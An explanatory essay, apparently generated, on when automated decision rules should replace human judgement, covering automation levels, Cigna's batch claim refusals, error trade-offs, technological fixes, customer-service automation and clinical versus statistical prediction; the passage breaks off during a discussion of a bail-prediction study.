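# When Automation Should Replace Human Judgement in Decisions, and When It Should Not

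## What does it mean for a machine to take over a judgement?

Automated decision-making is the use of a fixed procedure, today usually a computer program, to make a decision that a person would otherwise make, or to advise the person who makes it. Banks use it to grant loans, hospitals to read scans, courts to estimate whether a defendant will come back for trial, and welfare offices to check claims. The procedure can be as simple as a table of points that a clerk adds up by hand, or as complex as an AI model trained on millions of past cases. Both are decision rules, which take information about a case and produce a score, a recommendation or the decision itself.

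Human judgement means weighing a particular case that no fixed rule settles. A benefits officer who checks that a claimant has turned 18 is applying a rule. The officer has to use judgement if the law pays only people who had "good reason" to leave their last job and the claimant left to nurse a parent who has since recovered. Whether a task needs judgement depends little on how difficult it is, since working out a pension from forty years of contributions takes a lot of arithmetic but no judgement.

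The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which binds about 97 federal institutions, covers technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* excludes a program that turns away everyone under 18, if the regulation plainly sets that age, and a program that calculates a cost from a published formula. It includes programs that estimate the probability of fraud or recommend approving or refusing a benefit. Even a short checklist can count if officials drew up its criteria from their own experience and discretion, because the checklist then replaces an officer's judgement.

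Much real work mixes rule-following with judgement. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, places tasks on a continuum of rising uncertainty, from practised skill through rule-following to knowledge and expertise. Her main example is flying. When an engine light comes on, pilots look up the procedure and follow its steps. But one alarm can point to several faults, so working out which procedure fits is partly a judgement. The captain of US Airways Flight 1549 faced a choice further along the continuum in 2009, when he had lost his engines and had to pick between the Hudson River and a nearby airport.

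### Stages and levels

A machine can serve as a decision aid, giving advice or a score to a person who then decides. It can also make an automated decision, which takes effect without any person seriously considering the case. Many arrangements fall between these two, and engineers describe them by which part of the work the machine does and how much say it leaves to the person.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), the usual reference on this subject, divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing, and carrying out the choice. In a benefits office, gathering means fetching payroll records and bank statements, and analysing them might mean estimating the claimant's income. A person or a machine then decides whether to grant the claim, and the last stage is sending the money or the letter.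 A machine can do all of one stage without doing any of another. On Flight 1549 the captain chose to land on the river, while Cummings notes that the aircraft's control system trimmed the plane and computed the best gliding speed.

A machine can determine much of a decision without making the final choice. An officer who reads a generated summary instead of the file can weigh only the facts the summary includes. The Government of Canada counts such a summary as partial automation, even where an officer makes the final decision.

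How much say a person keeps in a decision can be described on a scale. Engineers had earlier worked from a 1951 list of what people and machines each do better, which encouraged them to think of replacing one with the other, according to *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human—Computer Configurations* (Mackeprang, Müller-Birn and Stauss, 2019). Sheridan and Verplank (1978) offered a graded alternative in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on steering underwater vehicles remotely. The version of the scale in common use has ten levels.

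| Level | What the computer does | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts unaided | Finding the way with a paper map |
| 2–4 | Offers all the options (2), a short list (3) or one suggestion (4) | A navigation app that proposes routes |
| 5–6 | Acts on its suggestion once the person approves (5), or unless the person stops it in time (6) | A phone that asks before it installs an update, or counts down to a restart that the owner can postpone |
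| 7–9 | Acts first, and informs the person every time (7), on request (8) or when its own program calls for it (9) | A bank's fraud filter that blocks a card payment and then texts the customer |
| 10 | Decides and acts without reference to the person | A car's airbag |

Levels 2 to 4 are decision aids. Levels 5 and 6 put a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve the output, or can change it, before it takes effect. Departing from the output is called an override. From level 7 upwards, the software acts before anyone has checked the output. A designer can set the level separately for each stage. For example, an office might let software fetch every record without being asked (level 10 for gathering) but only suggest an answer (level 4 for choosing).

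In *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024) call the scale extremely influential but contentious, partly because it leaves out how people and machines work together. They prefer three modes. In automation, the machine does the whole task. In augmentation, it gives information or a recommendation to a person, who decides. In collaboration, the person and the machine go back and forth, each round building on the last, as when a caseworker and a chatbot work through a complicated claim. No level in the table fits collaboration well. Other researchers use "augmentation" to mean that a person with a machine does better than the person alone, which is the more useful definition.

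### A signature without a judgement

Cummings observes that the scale mainly concerns who has the authority to make the final decision. This is a more awkward limitation, because a person can hold that authority without thinking about the case.

The American health insurer Cigna appears to have run a system of this kind. Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that a Cigna program called PXDX compared claims with a list of the tests and treatments that the company accepted for each diagnosis. The program flagged mismatches, and doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. According to internal documents, doctors refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director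 refused 121,000 claims in January and February of that year, which would allow less than ten seconds per claim even if the doctor had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days.

One of the refused claims came from Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a $350 blood test. The test confirmed the deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on appeal. An outside reviewer finally found the test medically necessary seven months after it was done. A team at Cigna had made a general judgement about which tests suit which diagnoses, but according to ProPublica, nobody at the company considered van Terheyden's own case before the first refusal went out with a doctor's name on it.

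Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them, and described PXDX as a way to speed up payment for routine screenings. The evidence against it is fairly strong for journalism, since it includes the company's own spreadsheets and accounts from former employees, but no court has tested it. Patients have sued in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. The court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) summarises allegations much like ProPublica's, which a court at that stage assumes are true but does not rule on. The judge also found, on the evidence so far, that the claims of three of the six plaintiffs had never gone through PXDX. In August 2026 the two sides were still questioning witnesses, and the trial was set for 30 November 2027, according to their *Joint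 Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

On the ten-level scale, PXDX would sit at level 5, because a doctor had to approve each refusal. But if the reporting is right, the refusals were still automated decisions, since no person seriously considered the case. Cigna's batches were designed deliberately, but human approval can also become a formality gradually through automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Lawyers call the human role that is required "meaningful human involvement" and have their own tests for it.

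### Counting errors

An invented example helps show what "better" means when people compare a machine with a person. A benefits office must grant or refuse each of 1,000 claims. Its staff are right on 80% of them, and a machine is right on 90%.

Those percentages measure accuracy, the share of all cases decided correctly. The staff decided 800 claims correctly and the machine 900. Measuring accuracy this way assumes that each claim has a correct answer. A claimant's age is easy to check, but when the question is whether someone had "good reason" to leave a job, the best available check may be what a careful panel would have concluded, and panels disagree.

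Accuracy also combines two kinds of mistake. If "positive" means a grant, a false positive is a grant to an ineligible person, and a false negative is a refusal to an eligible one. The labels depend on what the system looks for. In fraud detection, "positive" usually means "suspicious", so a false positive is an honest claimant under investigation.

Suppose that 700 of the 1,000 claimants are entitled to the benefit and 300 are not, and that the errors fall like this:

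| | Staff | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Entitled, and granted | 640 | 620 |
| Entitled, but refused (false negative) | 60 | 80 |
| Not entitled, and refused | 160 | 280 |
| Not entitled, but granted (false positive) | 140 | 20 |
| Right in total | 800 | 900 |

The machine makes half as many mistakes as the staff, but it wrongly refuses 20 more people. Which of them does less harm depends on how much worse a wrongful refusal is than a wrongful grant. If it is six times as bad, they do equal harm, since the staff's errors add up to 60 × 6 + 140 = 500 and the machine's to 80 × 6 + 20 = 500. The staff do less harm if the ratio is higher, and the machine does if it is lower. A ratio above six could be defensible, because a wrongful refusal might cost a family its rent while a wrongful grant costs the treasury one payment. An accuracy rate alone can mean little, because granting every claim in the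 table would be right 70% of the time.

Many machines give each claim a score rather than a yes or no, and the office chooses the score above which it grants a claim. A lower cut-off means fewer wrongful refusals but more wrongful grants, so choosing it is a judgement about which mistake is worse. The office makes that judgement once for all claimants instead of separately for each.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answer is right, which is different from accuracy. If a well-calibrated machine gives 800 answers with 95% confidence and 200 with 70%, it is right on 760 of the first group and 140 of the second, or 900 in all. The staff then know that 60 of its 100 errors are among those 200 claims, and the office could adopt deferral, a set rule by which the machine passes such claims to a person. A machine with the same accuracy that gave 99% confidence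 on every answer would be badly calibrated, while one that gave 90% on every answer would be perfectly calibrated. Neither machine's figures would help the staff find the errors. For sorting claims, confidence has to vary from case to case as well as match accuracy on average.

### Accuracy, combination and authority

Arguments about automation often run together three questions that the example keeps apart.

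In the benefits office, the machine is more accurate, deciding 900 claims correctly while the human decides 800 correctly. The only way to find out which is more accurate is to have both decide the same claims and measure their decisions against the same standard of what is right.

The two accuracy figures are not enough to tell how well the staff and the machine would do together. Suppose that staff who see the machine's advice get 850 claims right. This improves on their own 800, so it is augmentation in the sense of a result, but the office would have done better to use the machine alone. Synergy, which computer scientists often call complementarity, means beating the better of the two, which here requires more than 900 correct claims. Whether that is possible depends on where the errors fall. If the staff also get all 100 of the machine's mistakes wrong, no method of choosing between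 the two answers can beat 900. If the staff are right on all 100, choosing perfectly between the answers would give 1,000, but that requires knowing which answer to trust on each claim. Irons and colleagues report, as a hypothesis from earlier research, that combining people and AI may raise accuracy when they make different kinds of errors.

Mackeprang and colleagues distinguish what can be automated from what should be. Accuracy is only one consideration in deciding what should be automated, and responsibility is another. Irons and colleagues cite the view that people should have control over the decisions they must answer for, especially when the stakes are high. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive, as it stood in April 2024, required departments to rate each system on four levels by the likely impact of its decisions. At the lower two levels, where effects are probably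 reversible and brief, a decision could be made without direct human involvement. At the upper two, where effects can be hard to reverse or permanent, a person had to make the final decision. This rule did not depend on the machine's accuracy, so if the refusals in the benefits office fell into the upper levels, an officer would have to decide them even though the machine is right on 100 more claims.

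## Why do organisations choose a technical solution first?

A benefits office that decides 200 of every 1,000 claims wrongly could train its staff, hire more of them, ask for a simpler law or buy a machine. Buying the machine is a technological fix, an attempt to use technology to solve a human or social problem with little change to people's behaviour or institutions. Alvin Weinberg, the physicist who popularised the phrase in the 1960s while running Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, used it to recommend such solutions, but many people now use it as an insult.

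Weinberg (1966) argued in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* that social problems are hard because solving them means persuading many people to behave differently, often against their short-term interests. Solving a technical problem takes far fewer decisions. For example, a woman on the contraceptive pill has to stay motivated every day, but one who accepts an intrauterine device has to decide only once. Taking another example from the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, Weinberg wrote that making cars safer is a quicker and probably surer way to cut road deaths than campaigning for careful driving. Technical success is also easier to recognise. In an earlier lecture, *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), Weinberg pointed out that a rocket either reaches orbit or blows up on the launching pad, whereas nobody can say when a city is renewed enough.

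He agreed with his critics that technology would never replace social reform. He called technological fixes "incomplete and metastable" because they tend to be fragile and to replace one social problem with another. But he thought technology could make hard problems easier and allow more time to solve them.

One of Weinberg's own proposals shows how a technical fix can miss the cause of a problem. After six days of rioting in August 1965 in Watts, a Black district of Los Angeles, he wrote to an adviser to President Johnson suggesting air conditioners for slum dwellers, because riots usually happened in hot weather. Police brutality had set off the riots, according to a review in Technology and Society, and cooler flats would have done nothing about that. By the end of 1966, Weinberg was listing the idea among the "really fanciful" fixes.

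Weinberg also noticed that people can favour a technical answer for reasons unrelated to its merits. He doubted that Americans would have worried so much about running out of energy if nuclear power had not offered a neat solution. When President Johnson's government turned to poverty and decaying cities, the institutions available to it were laboratories full of engineers. An organisation with a large software department similarly has engineers available when a problem arises.

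### Solutionism

Evgeny Morozov argues that a solution can come before the problem it is meant to solve. His 2013 book *To Save Everything, Click Here*, excerpted in Policy Options, attacks "solutionism", the habit of recasting complicated social situations as neat problems with computable answers. He argues that inefficiency and ambiguity are often "virtues in disguise", so a fix can succeed and still do harm if its designers never asked whether the thing they removed was a defect.

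Some unemployment rules pay benefits to people who had "good reason" to leave a job. To a programmer, the phrase looks like a gap in the specification, but the legislature may have left it vague on purpose so that officers could deal with reasons nobody had foreseen. A program that accepted only twelve listed reasons would be faster and more consistent, but it would apply a different rule from the one the legislature passed.

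Morozov also worries that cheap fixes will displace the alternatives. One online-education company, for example, graded students by averaging the marks given by five random classmates. He expects cost-conscious administrators to choose whatever produces the most graduates per dollar, and support for more demanding reforms to decline.

Powell (2013), in *Book Review*, found that Morozov hardly developed his critique beyond the point that "it's not all about the internet". The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll put a sharper objection to Morozov in their interview, *The Folly of Technological Solutionism*. Morozov keeps his phone and internet cable in a safe with a timed lock so that he doesn't have to resist checking his email every half hour. Schüll asked how this differed from the self-control apps he condemns. He conceded that the safe does nothing about the companies that created the distraction,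 but said he used the time it saved to write against solutions like it.

That answer is charming but not very good. Still, the example of the safe suggests that a technical fix is least troubling when the person it constrains chose which problem to solve and accepted the remedy, whereas a benefits claimant has usually done neither.

Technological fixes also have philosophical defenders. Hight and Norbisrath (2021) argue in *The social nature of technology fixes* that a fix is neither good nor bad in itself, and that people blame the technology when they have misjudged the problem. Hardly anyone regrets spectacles, which are a technological fix. The results were worse at a copper smelter in Montana, which installed a device in 1923 to cut its arsenic emissions by about two-thirds. The company sold some of the captured arsenic to insecticide makers, and more than 250,000 cubic yards of arsenic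 dust remained on the site when the plant closed in 1981.

Their best case is the London Ambulance Service, which switched to computerised dispatch on 26 October 1992. The designers had largely ignored the dispatchers and crews, and had assumed that people working under great stress would enter nearly perfect information the first time. Errors set off alarms, which filled the screens and caused more errors. Dispatch times reached three hours, and at least 20 people may have died as a result. A public inquiry found that during the first two days the system mostly did what its designers intended. A later team began by asking the dispatchers what they needed, tried out prototypes with them, and produced a computerised system that worked.

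Both projects automated the same task, so comparing them supports the claim that an organisation can choose a fix well or badly. But "neutral" seems too strong a word for the 1992 system, because its design reflected a mistaken view of human behaviour, and people waiting for ambulances suffered as a result.

### Where the preference comes from

Engineers' training is part of the explanation. Cummings, who spent more than a decade teaching engineers to consider the human operator, writes that they are trained to reduce disturbances and make systems predictable. Many control engineers regard the person as "a mere disturbance" that good design can remove. Most have little training in how people work with complex systems, so they tend to shrink the human role when they look for clear numerical criteria. This is one expert's observation, not a survey, but it fits how the ambulance designers worked.

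Removing variation is often right, but it can cause problems. Cummings describes driverless mining trucks that followed their routes so exactly that they wore ruts in the road, until programmers added some randomness. Decisions about people vary both because officers differ and because cases differ. A benefits office wants to remove the variation between officers, but a procedure that makes decisions more uniform can easily remove some of the variation between cases too.

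Accident inquiries that blame "human error" add to the pressure for a technical solution. In 2015 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration assigned the "critical reason" for 94% of the crashes in a large sample to the driver. Promoters of self-driving cars repeated the figure as if removing drivers would prevent nearly all crashes. The agency had used "critical reason" to mean the immediate reason for the event that made a crash unavoidable. This is often the last failure in a chain, and the agency warned against reading it as the cause. If a driver crashes after missing a stop sign behind an overgrown tree, the last failure is the driver's, even though pruning the tree would also have prevented the crash.

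Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009 after ice in its airspeed sensors gave the pilots false readings. Cummings attributes the crash to pilot error, but adds that the pilots had never gained the knowledge or expertise to cope with such uncertainty. Here too, an airline could respond with better sensors, more training or more automation. If the crash is described only as "pilot error", automation sounds like the obvious choice.

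Labour costs also favour a technical solution, and a machine does not have to be very good to cost less than a worker. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, argue that the greater threat to jobs comes from "so-so" automation, which displaces workers but raises productivity only slightly. Brilliant technologies also displace workers, but they raise productivity enough to create demand for labour elsewhere. The usual examples of so-so automation are self-checkout tills and automated phone menus. Suppose a call costs a company $10 when a person answers it and $9.50 when a machine does. The 5% saving is reason enough for the company to switch, even though the economy as a whole gains very little.

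The tax system may also encourage firms to automate. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates that the United States taxes labour at an effective rate of 25.5–33.5%, compared with 10% for software and equipment in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform. In the paper's model, if other taxes stayed the same, an extra tax of 10.15% on automation would be optimal. Firms would then automate a task only if the machine cut costs by more than that. The $9.50 machine would no longer be worth buying, but one that handled the call for $8 would be.

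Other tax specialists dispute the premise. Michel (2026) argues in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* that firms deduct wages in full in the year they pay them, so letting them deduct a machine at once is equal treatment. He attributes the low figure for capital largely to a mistake about timing, and thinks that labour and capital bear roughly similar taxes overall. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, or ITEP (2026), takes the opposite side. It compares a $500,000 machine, which a firm can generally deduct immediately, with $500,000 of wages, which the firm deducts over ten years. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the firm also pays for the machine immediately and for the worker over ten years. The machine has a clearer advantage if the firm borrows to buy it, because the firm then gets the deduction before it makes most of the repayments.

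Sharfuddin (2025) argues in *A Proactive Response to AI-Driven Job Displacement* that the tax code makes it easier to invest in machines than in the workers who must learn to use them. This narrower complaint may matter more to an organisation choosing between a new system and better-trained staff. The $9.50 machine is cheaper even before tax, whoever is right about the tax code.

The 50 cents saved on each call also appears in the company's accounts, but much of what the company gives up does not. At a self-checkout the shopper does the cashier's work, as Robohub's *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality* observes, and no shop records the shopper's time as a cost. The problem is worse when the decisions are about people. A benefits office can count the claims it decides per hour from the first day, but it may never hear from an entitled person who is refused and gives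 up. Its records are also unfair to experienced officers, because they include the mistakes those officers made but rarely the ones they prevented.

Finally, checking a machine's work takes staff, and an organisation may no longer have them. At ten minutes a claim, one officer would need about four weeks to review 1,000 claims. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that the human in the loop was "untenable" in government because "we just don't have the resources anymore".

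Rojas was talking about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, on the department's computer networks, not about decisions on farm payments or food aid. He also wanted the agents to have minimal privileges and the department to monitor them continuously. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, supported keeping humans in the loop. Still, the argument from resources would apply equally to a claims office, however well the machine performs. A budget cut can turn a decision aid into an automated decision-maker even if nobody has found that the machine makes better decisions than people.

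### The argument from safety engineering

These pressures are weak reasons to prefer a machine. Safety engineers have a better one, based on a "hierarchy of controls" that ranks protective measures from most to least reliable and puts physical barriers well above training and vigilance. The standard version has five levels, which the right-hand column below loosely extends to the benefits office.

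| Level | Solvent fumes in a workshop | Wrongful refusals in a benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Drop the step that needs solvent | Repeal the condition that causes the refusals |
| Substitution | Switch to a water-based cleaner | Replace a vague condition with one that payroll records can settle |
| Engineering controls | Install an extraction hood | Use a form that will not accept an impossible date |
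| Administrative controls | Train staff, put up warning signs, shorten shifts | Train staff, issue checklists, add a second reviewer |
| Protective equipment | Hand out respirators | Give free advice to claimants who appeal |

Hospital gas cylinders show why engineering controls rank so high. An anaesthetic machine can take small cylinders of oxygen and of nitrous oxide, and a patient who gets pure nitrous oxide instead of oxygen can die within minutes. A warning label works only if the person changing the cylinder reads it every time, including at the end of a night shift. The alternative is a connector that fits only the right cylinder. Each gas has its own pattern of holes in the cylinder valve, and each bracket on the machine has pins that match only one pattern.

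If a hospital changes 10,000 cylinders a year and its staff pick up the wrong one once in every 1,000 changes, they make ten mistakes a year. If staff catch nine of those by reading the labels, one wrong cylinder still reaches a patient. The pins stop all ten, unless someone has damaged or removed them. This is Weinberg's argument on a small scale, since one decision by a designer replaces 10,000 acts of attention. It is a good argument, and anyone who dismisses technological fixes in general has to explain why the hospital should prefer the label.

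Whether the argument extends to judging varied cases is another matter. The pins work because nitrous oxide in the oxygen bracket is wrong for every patient, and the designer knew that in advance. They also never turn away the right cylinder. A check that a claimant has turned 18 is similar, provided that the recorded date of birth is correct. (The pins have the same limitation: they respond to the shape of the valve, and would accept an oxygen cylinder that the supplier had filled with the wrong gas.)

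Deciding whether somebody had "good reason" to leave a job is very different. No one can list all the good reasons beforehand, and the same fact, such as a sick parent, may settle one case and be irrelevant in the next. Cummings calls optimisation algorithms "brittle" because they can use only the measurable variables that their designers thought critical. A decision rule can only estimate an answer here. The machine in the invented benefits office refused 80 of the 700 people who were entitled to the money, or about one in nine, an error rate that a hospital would not accept in a cylinder connector.

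The machine could still be the better choice, but the office would then have to justify it by comparing its errors with people's. Calling the machine an engineering control would not make it nearly certain to work, as the connector is.

The hierarchy also gives less support to the common compromise in which a machine recommends and a person checks. A recommendation on a screen is closer to a warning label than to a pin, because the check depends on vigilance. Cummings cites research showing that people struggle to stay focused for more than 20 to 30 minutes. Elimination ranks above any device, so an office following the hierarchy would ask whether it needed the troublesome condition at all before it automated enforcing it.

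Barriers can protect judgement as well as replace it. If ProPublica's account of Cigna is right, doctors signed refusals without opening the files, which was a known hazard and wrong in every case that called for medical review. Software that blocked a signature until the doctor had opened the file would be an engineering control. It would stop doctors from signing in batches, though it could not make them think about each case.

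### Reversals, and replacements that lasted

Companies have gone furthest in replacing people with AI in customer service, and their reversals there have drawn the most attention. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its new assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in a month. That was two-thirds of its customer-service chats, or the work of 700 full-time agents by the company's estimate. Customers finished in under two minutes, down from eleven. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

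On 1 November 2026 IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) still listed Klarna, along with the carmaker Ford, among companies rehiring workers after AI had disappointed them. But Klarna never switched its assistant off. In late 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than at its launch. Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026), a press release of 17 November, introduced another assistant, which finds products and buys them for customers over WhatsApp and iMessage. Restoring a human option for some customers was a significant correction, but "reversal" overstates it because Klarna was also automating more of its business.

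In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. The union said that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that it had not properly considered all the relevant business factors, and let the 45 employees keep their jobs. It had misjudged how much work would be left for people, a mistake to expect when a saving is easier to count than the remaining workload. The case is little evidence of how well the bot answered questions.

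Many automated replacements for human work have lasted. Automatic exchanges replaced the operators who connected telephone calls by hand. According to Cummings, autopilots hold an aircraft's height and heading for hours more steadily than a pilot can, and Hight and Norbisrath report that computerised ambulance dispatch is now common and works well. A telephone caller supplies the right answer by dialling the number, and an autopilot has reliable instruments that show at once when the aircraft has drifted. A customer asking when a refund will arrive often provides both a clear question and a quick sign if the answer is wrong, but a customer disputing a charge may provide neither.

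The recent cases cannot show how often replacement fails, because reporters are more likely to cover a company that rehires its staff than one that automated its phone line in 2024 and was satisfied.

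## Do machines decide better than experts?

Psychologists were comparing experts with decision rules long before AI models were on sale. Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist at the University of Minnesota, set out the question in a short book in 1954. If a psychologist and a formula both use the same file to predict whether a prisoner will commit another crime after his release, which will be right more often?

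Meehl called the psychologist's method clinical prediction, though it isn't limited to clinics. A parole board uses it when its members read the file, discuss it and reach a view. In statistical prediction, which later writers often call "mechanical", a decision rule gives the answer. The two methods differ in how they combine evidence, not in how they collect it. A formula can include an interviewer's impression that the prisoner is hostile, as long as the interviewer records it as a number.

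Meehl found about 20 studies that compared formulas with clinicians. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the formulas were more accurate in almost every study, although they used only part of the information that the clinicians had. Meehl himself wrote, more cautiously, that the formula had done about as well as the clinician, or better, in all but one of the studies. He also admitted to "defects and ambiguities" in the evidence (quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*).

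Many more studies followed. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) combined 136 of them in a meta-analysis, *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, by converting the results to a common scale and averaging them. Each study compared people's predictions with those of a mechanical procedure for the same outcomes in health or human behaviour. The mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts' predictions were clearly better in 6–16%.

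Roughly half the studies were therefore close to a tie, though people sometimes quote the result as a decisive win for the formula. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, described the mechanical method as "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the clinical one, which is true in large part because it counts ties. A tie still favours the formula, because it usually costs much less than an expert. A later review of 67 studies in mental health, *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), found a gap of similar size, with statistical methods 13% more accurate in the most stringent comparisons.

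Luchins (2012), in *Clinical Expertise and the Limits of Explicit Knowledge*, objects that these comparisons tested single decisions in the laboratory, and that attempts to use the formulas in medical practice have generally failed. This objection is fair for a doctor who sees a patient for months and changes the treatment as she learns more. It is weaker for parole boards and benefits officers, who often make one decision from a file.

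### Why simple rules do so well

Many of the procedures that outperformed experts were very simple. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment* (2005), the philosophers Bishop and Trout suggest that experts should sometimes hand their cases over to "a simple formula that a smart 8-year-old could solve".

A 1970 experiment described by Kahneman and Klein helps explain why that might be good advice. Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to say from personality-test profiles which patients were psychotic and which were neurotic. He then estimated statistically how much weight each clinician gave to each of the test's 11 scales, which produced 29 formulas, each imitating one clinician. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

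Each formula in the experiment contained only knowledge of psychosis that its clinician already used. Its advantage was that it applied that knowledge the same way every time, whereas people often reach different conclusions when they see the same file twice.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call this unwanted variation "noise" in their 2021 book of that name. They distinguish it from bias, which is error in a consistent direction. If noise is the standard deviation of the judgements, the two combine in a simple way:

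mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose a claimant earns $1,000 a month, and half the officers in an office would estimate $900 and the other half $1,100. Their average is right, so their bias is zero, but their noise is $100 and their mean squared error is 10,000. A rule that always gives $950 has a bias of $50 and no noise, so its mean squared error is 2,500. Despite its bias, the rule gives the claimant a more accurate estimate than any of the officers would. Real offices can be much noisier. At an insurance company that the book describes, the premiums that two underwriters set for the same customer typically differed by 55%, while executives had expected about 10%.

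The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that formulas could beat experts even if they gave every factor the same weight. For example, a university might score applicants out of ten on grades, an admissions test and references, and the ideal formula might count grades three times and the test twice. An applicant with 8, 7 and 7 beats one with 6, 5 and 6 by 45 to 34 under the ideal formula, and by 22 to 17 if everything counts equally. Changing the weights can affect the ranking only when the two applicants have different strengths, and often doesn't even then. An admissions tutor who is swayed by references one day and by grades the next can easily do worse than a formula whose weights are wrong but consistent. Somebody still has to know which factors to include, and Dawes left that to the experts.

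Experts also often fail to learn from their mistakes. A statistician fits a formula to known outcomes, but a clinician may never hear how a patient fared, and even one who does may not learn from it. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt he knew each candidate and could foresee how they would do in combat. Figures from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained just as confident about the next candidate. He called this feeling the "illusion of validity".

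### When to trust an expert's intuition

Klein, by contrast, studied firefighting commanders who made good decisions under great time pressure. They usually thought of only one plan, ran through it in their minds and went ahead if it seemed to work. Other researchers in his tradition studied nurses who could tell that a premature baby had a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how they knew, but careful interviews revealed the signs they were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature.

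Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree when they wrote their paper together, but they agreed that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The situation must contain cues that reliably indicate the outcome, and the expert must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. A burning building probably gives signs before it collapses, and an experienced commander has seen many fires. A stock trader may have just as much experience, but share prices already reflect any useful public information, so the trader has little left to learn from. Similarly, when Philip Tetlock tested experts on long-range political forecasts for 15 years, they did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

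Feedback can also mislead. One physician in the early twentieth century believed he could sense which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands between patients, so his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease.

An expert's job title is a poor guide to how reliable their judgement is, because the same person may meet the conditions for one task and not for another. Auditors can be good with accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. Confidence is no better a guide, since it tends to depend on how neatly the evidence fits together, even when the evidence is weak.

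Someone who meets both conditions may still perform worse than a formula. Klein's colleagues usually compare experts with the best people in the same profession, and Kahneman's compare them with the best available statistical model. A clinician can easily match the best in the profession and still do worse than the model.

### The broken leg

Meehl also described the best reason for overruling a formula. Suppose a formula predicts, from a professor's habits, that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but a colleague knows that the professor broke his leg this morning. Broken legs are too rare for anyone to have included them in the formula, so the colleague should ignore its prediction.

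Dawes, David Faust and Meehl wrote in 1989 that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula "apparently identify too many 'exceptions'" (quoted in CogSci Summaries). They found that clinicians were more accurate when they simply accepted the formula's answer.

Overriding a yes-or-no answer reverses it, so overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of the overridden answers were wrong. The machine in the invented benefits office was wrong on 100 of 1,000 claims, so an officer who overrode it at random would correct a mistake only one time in ten. If an officer instead overrides 60 claims that she thinks are exceptions, and the machine was wrong on 20 of them, she has done far better than chance. But she has also made 40 correct decisions wrong, so the office drops from 900 correct claims to 880.

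Overturning decisions can be worthwhile even if most of them were right, when the mistakes this corrects do more harm than the mistakes it introduces. If a wrongful refusal is twice as bad as a wrongful grant, overturning refusals is worthwhile when more than a third of them were mistakes.

### Judges and bail

Bail is the most closely studied high-stakes decision in which experts have been compared with decision rules. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home until the trial or waits in jail. The decision depends largely on whether the judge predicts that the defendant will return to court and stay out of trouble. Judges make many such predictions but get poor feedback. They may not hear what happened to the people they released, and they can never find out what the people they jailed would have done.

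*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used records of about 758,000 New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013 to train a machine-learning model that predicted risk from a defendant's age, criminal record and current charges. It then simulated a policy of jailing defendants before trial in order of predicted risk. The main outcome, which the paper calls "crime", was failure to appear in court, the only risk that New York law told judges to consider. The policy could have cut this outcome by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges had, or kept it at the same level while jailing up to 41.9% fewer people.

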